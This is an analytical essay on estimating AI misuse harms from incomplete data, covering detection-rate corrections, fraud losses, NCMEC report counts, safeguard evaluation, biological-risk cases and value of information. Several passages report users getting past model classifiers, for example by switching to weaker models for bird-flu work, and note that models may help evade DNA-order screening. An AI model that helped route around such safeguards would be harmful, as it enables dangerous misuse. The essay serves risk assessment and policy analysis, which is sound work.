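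### When correction reverses a ranking

To compare harms, a team has to correct each count for the cases it did not see and weight the result by severity:

estimated harm = observed cases ÷ share of cases seen × severity

In this invented example, harm A is common and mild, and harm B is rarer, more serious and harder to detect:

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cases | 1,000 | 10 |
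| Severity per case | 1 | 20 |
| Observed cases × severity | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of all cases seen | 50% | 1% to 10% |
| Estimated cases | 2,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Estimated cases × severity | 2,000 | 2,000 to 20,000 |

After correction, B is at least as serious as A and possibly ten times as serious, although A looks five times as serious as B in the raw figures.

The reversal depends on guesses about B's detection rate and severity. If the team sees 20% of B cases, B's total falls to 1,000, half of A's. If B's severity is 5 instead of 20, its total is between 500 and 5,000, and either harm could be larger. Chance also affects the observed counts, because a process that averages ten observed cases a year could easily produce six or fifteen in a given year.

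Estimates of fraud losses can depend heavily on the assumed share of victims who report. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy 2* multiplies the losses that Americans report to the FBI by 7.1, because a 2017 government survey found that only about 14% of financial fraud victims report to law enforcement. Some studies put the rate at 4–5%, which would mean multiplying by 20 to 25. The group's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025. If that estimate uses the same 7.1 multiplier, victims reported about $890 million in losses, and the lower reporting rates would raise the estimate to between $18 billion and $22 billion.

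Using the multiplier to estimate total losses also assumes that victims who don't report lost as much on average as those who do. If people are more likely to report large losses, 7.1 is too high for money lost, even if it is right for the number of victims. But reports can also lead to an underestimate of AI-enabled fraud, because victims may not realise that the fraudster used AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, gives a range instead. Older Americans reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimated that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The FTC's upper estimate for 2023 was $61.5 billion. Someone who compared that with the lower estimate for 2024 would conclude that fraud against older people had fallen sharply,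 even though reported losses had risen.

Severity is just as uncertain, and depends on whose losses are counted. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed the relevant type of risk in their financial filings for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. A provider that judged severity by its own legal and financial exposure would give these harms almost no weight.

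Average severity can also hide a few disastrous cases. Suppose 99 out of 100 B cases do no damage and the other does 2,000 units. The average is still 20, but ten observed cases would have about a 90% chance of including no disastrous ones, in which case the team would conclude that B was harmless.

### Effort follows detection

A team that assigns investigators according to last year's cases can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose hacking and fraud are equally common on a service, and each of 100 investigators finds five cases a year. If 60 work on hacking and 40 on fraud, they find 300 hacking cases and 200 fraud cases. If the manager divides next year's staff in proportion to those cases, the split will again be 60 and 40, and the figures will seem to confirm the decision every year. If the manager instead moves ten people a year to whichever problem produced more cases, nobody will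 be working on fraud after four years.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, 2017) proves that this kind of loop can arise in a mathematical model of police patrols. Software that learns from crimes the police discover can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. By the same logic, tips from outsiders will not fully correct the gaps in a provider's own detection of misuse.

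Ensign showed that changing the software's input data can prevent the loop. A provider could make a simple correction by dividing the number of cases by the number of investigators, which in the example gives five for both hacking and fraud. This comparison is fair only if hacking and fraud are equally easy to detect, so the provider should also reserve some staff to review random samples.

New detection can also make a problem appear to grow suddenly. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that child-exploitation reports linked to generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of these, with no information anyone could act on. Amazon had scanned billions of items from the public web before using them to train its models, and reported what its software flagged. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 flagged items and found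 that the other 99.6% were false alarms. Amazon retracted those reports.

A blog post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes how hard the number was to interpret at first. Its author had doubted that some 380,000 Amazon reports meant 380,000 AI-generated images, but newspaper coverage did not explain what the reports were about. Bloomberg then reported that they all concerned known abuse material in training data. The human review later contradicted that explanation for nearly all of the flagged items.

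NCMEC counted only about 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material, roughly 0.5% of the total. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to make such material from an uploaded file and a text prompt. More than 133,000 lacked enough information to show how AI was involved. Reports rose about sixfold even when Amazon's are excluded, so one company's error does not explain all of the growth. NCMEC's count of more than 275 children identified as direct victims in 2024 and 2025 is a better starting point for planning help for victims, although it is certainly incomplete.

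### Safeguards hide what they prevent

When a safeguard works, people see less of the misuse it was meant to stop and may decide they never needed it. Emergency planners call this the preparedness paradox. Suppose 1,000 people seek a model's help with a serious crime and a classifier stops 980 of them. Someone who sees only the 20 successes might remove the classifier to save money, and all 1,000 could then succeed.

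Anthropic describes a researcher outside the United States who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. All the exchanges took place on two of the company's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers block such work on its stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help. Because this evidence comes from weak models, it doesn't show that a stronger one without classifiers would have helped as little.

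A company can also use this argument to defend a useless safeguard. If nobody observes any misuse, the safeguard may have stopped it all, or nobody may have attempted any. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra protections. The protections may be the reason, but hackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or investigators may have missed the hacking.

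Counting blocked attempts helps separate these explanations, although the count misses people who are deterred from trying. The provider can test the safeguard more directly by having red-teamers attack the same model with and without it.

### Old logs and new models

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure risk of up to 28% per flight. That limit applies only if the next flight takes place under similar conditions.

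An upper limit on the misuse rate of one model doesn't apply to a more capable one. If a provider finds no successful misuse in a million conversations with an old model, the upper limit for that model is about three in a million. The next model may succeed where the old one always failed, as happened with OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, and more people may then think misuse is worth trying.

Anthropic reports a less dramatic change in biology. Its tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Logs from 2025 are still a reasonable guide to misuse that requires no new ability, such as translating scam messages, but not to misuse that only newer models could support.

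### The case of biological weapons

Few cases of biological misuse have been observed, but many researchers are concerned about what models can do. Anthropic's September 2026 report contains five biological cases, and the company believes no other private company has published such evidence. None is a confirmed attempt to build a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It writes that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats" but of significant dual-use research by people who evade its controls.

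In one case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, escape the immune system. The classifiers allowed the work because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In another case, a researcher built a system for designing drugs from animal venoms. The system could also produce paralysing agents.

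Some researchers may not know that their work is for a weapon, and their usage logs would contain no sign of one. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, in which most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

A provider that has found no cases of a type of misuse cannot estimate the number of attempts by dividing its count by the share it detects, because the result is always zero. It can only calculate an upper limit, and only if it would detect some share of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being detected and the provider has found none, there could have been up to about 300 attempts, at 95% confidence.

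The evidence about capability is also ambiguous. In February, Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the announcement, the company describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end.

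*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines one such judgement, Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The review notes that this judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations, which a company may struggle to repeat for every new model.

### Observed harm or tested capability

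Some researchers would give most weight to harm that has already occurred. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude, and a cost-benefit calculation based on them is just as uncertain.

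They favour assessing marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. Information about biological weapons is already online, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Controls on materials and equipment therefore work against attackers whether or not they use AI. A model often cannot distinguish a harmful dual-use request from a harmless one, and restricting models would also take useful tools away from defenders.

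In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated harm, partly because they burden companies and users who have done nothing wrong. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain little time. Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that software has found security flaws far faster than people for years, and that defenders adopted these freely available tools.

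Under frontier safety frameworks, by contrast, a company commits in advance to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, even if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now contains a table that matches capability thresholds with the protections Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. The main argument for acting early is that some harms leave no chance to learn from experience. A government could not improve its defenses by studying a thousand engineered pandemics, the way a bank improves its filters by studying fraud cases.

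Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence favours harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, so anyone who waits for it will systematically neglect other harms. They also warn that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Tests can reveal dangers before anyone is hurt, though they also miss some. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in testing is usually only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 deployed systems.

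Sceptics can reply that a test threshold is a poor substitute for measuring risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk" and finds little guidance on how to combine them with other evidence. Anthropic concedes that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that its uncertainty was a weak argument for others to act. Broad restrictions on biological content can also block scientists working on vaccines.

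People who would act on what models can do can answer that marginal risk is even harder to measure in time. They also object to relying on later defences, such as the systems that screen DNA orders for hazardous sequences. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* lists evading these systems among the tasks with which models are becoming more useful. If models can help with that, one of the main barriers outside the model depends partly on what the model can do. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accordingly treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

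Neither side takes an absolute position. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the biological risk is real, that AI might give attackers a temporary advantage in hacking, and that limiting access may help for a short time. They also complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI. Like Casper and colleagues, they want "evidence-seeking policies", such as transparency rules requiring companies to reveal more.

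Uncertainty about a probability also matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is between 0.001% and 1%, an attack would cost $100 billion, and a safeguard would halve the chance. The safeguard is then worth between $500,000 and $500 million a year. If it is a classifier that costs $300,000 a year, it is justified even at the lowest probability, while a ban that costs $10 billion a year would not be justified even at the highest. The decision depends on the probability only if the safeguard costs between $500,000 and $500 million a year.

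Narayanan and Kapoor could object that these limits are also guesses, and that a loss of freedom can't be measured in dollars. Others could say that $100 billion is far too low for a pandemic. Both objections are reasonable, but they apply mainly to measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. The case for cheap safeguards that a company can later remove holds under a wide range of assumptions.

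### Which measurement to buy first

A measurement is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal would reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. This value is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the signal.

In the example of harms A and B, suppose a team can assign one new unit to either harm, and the unit will prevent half of whichever harm it is assigned to. The team is most uncertain about the share of B cases it sees, which could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. But if B's severity is known to be 20, B is at least as harmful as A across that whole range. The team can therefore choose B without knowing the share, so a study to measure it has no value for this decision.

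Now suppose the team knows that it sees 5% of B cases, which means there are 200, but thinks severities of 2 and 20 equally likely:

| | Severity of B is 2 | Severity of B is 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by working on A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm prevented by working on B | 200 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Harm prevented by choosing after learning the severity | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

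Without more information, the team should work on B, which would prevent an expected 1,100 units of harm. Learning the severity first would raise the expected amount to 1,500, so perfect information is worth 400 units.

A real study is worth less than perfect information. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026), which concerns companies' trials of AI, treats the value of perfect information only as an upper bound and then examines what the specific experiment can reveal. If a panel of experts would identify B's severity correctly 80% of the time, following its advice would prevent 1,320 units on average, so the panel is worth 220 units. Labelling another million conversations would be worth nothing here, however accurate the labels, because they would not reveal B's severity.

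*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that when two evaluations are about equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary. It also notes that such comparisons are difficult, because an evaluation can be informative about one aspect of a risk and unreliable about another.

A safety team can turn this into a short procedure:

1. State a range for the harm, along with the assumed severity and share of cases seen.
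2. Name the dominant bias, the one that could move the estimate furthest.
3. Ask which further measurement could change the decision, and whether the result would arrive in time.
4. Buy that measurement first, if it is worth more than it costs.

For a new model's biological safeguards, the number of misuse attempts could range from none to perhaps hundreds, and the main source of bias is that the logs come from weaker models. A trial of the new model with trained biologists could change the decision, while sampling more old conversations would not. However, the company may have to release or withhold the model before the trial ends. Until then, it can keep the classifiers on and give verified scientists wider access. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its own cases, writing that trusted-user programmes seem the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

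The estimates above put losses from AI-enabled fraud at about $6 billion to $22 billion a year, and the main source of bias is the unknown share of victims who report. A government deciding how large a victim-support service to build may need a better survey of losses. But if $6 billion in losses is enough to justify opening one, the government can decide to open it without waiting for the survey.
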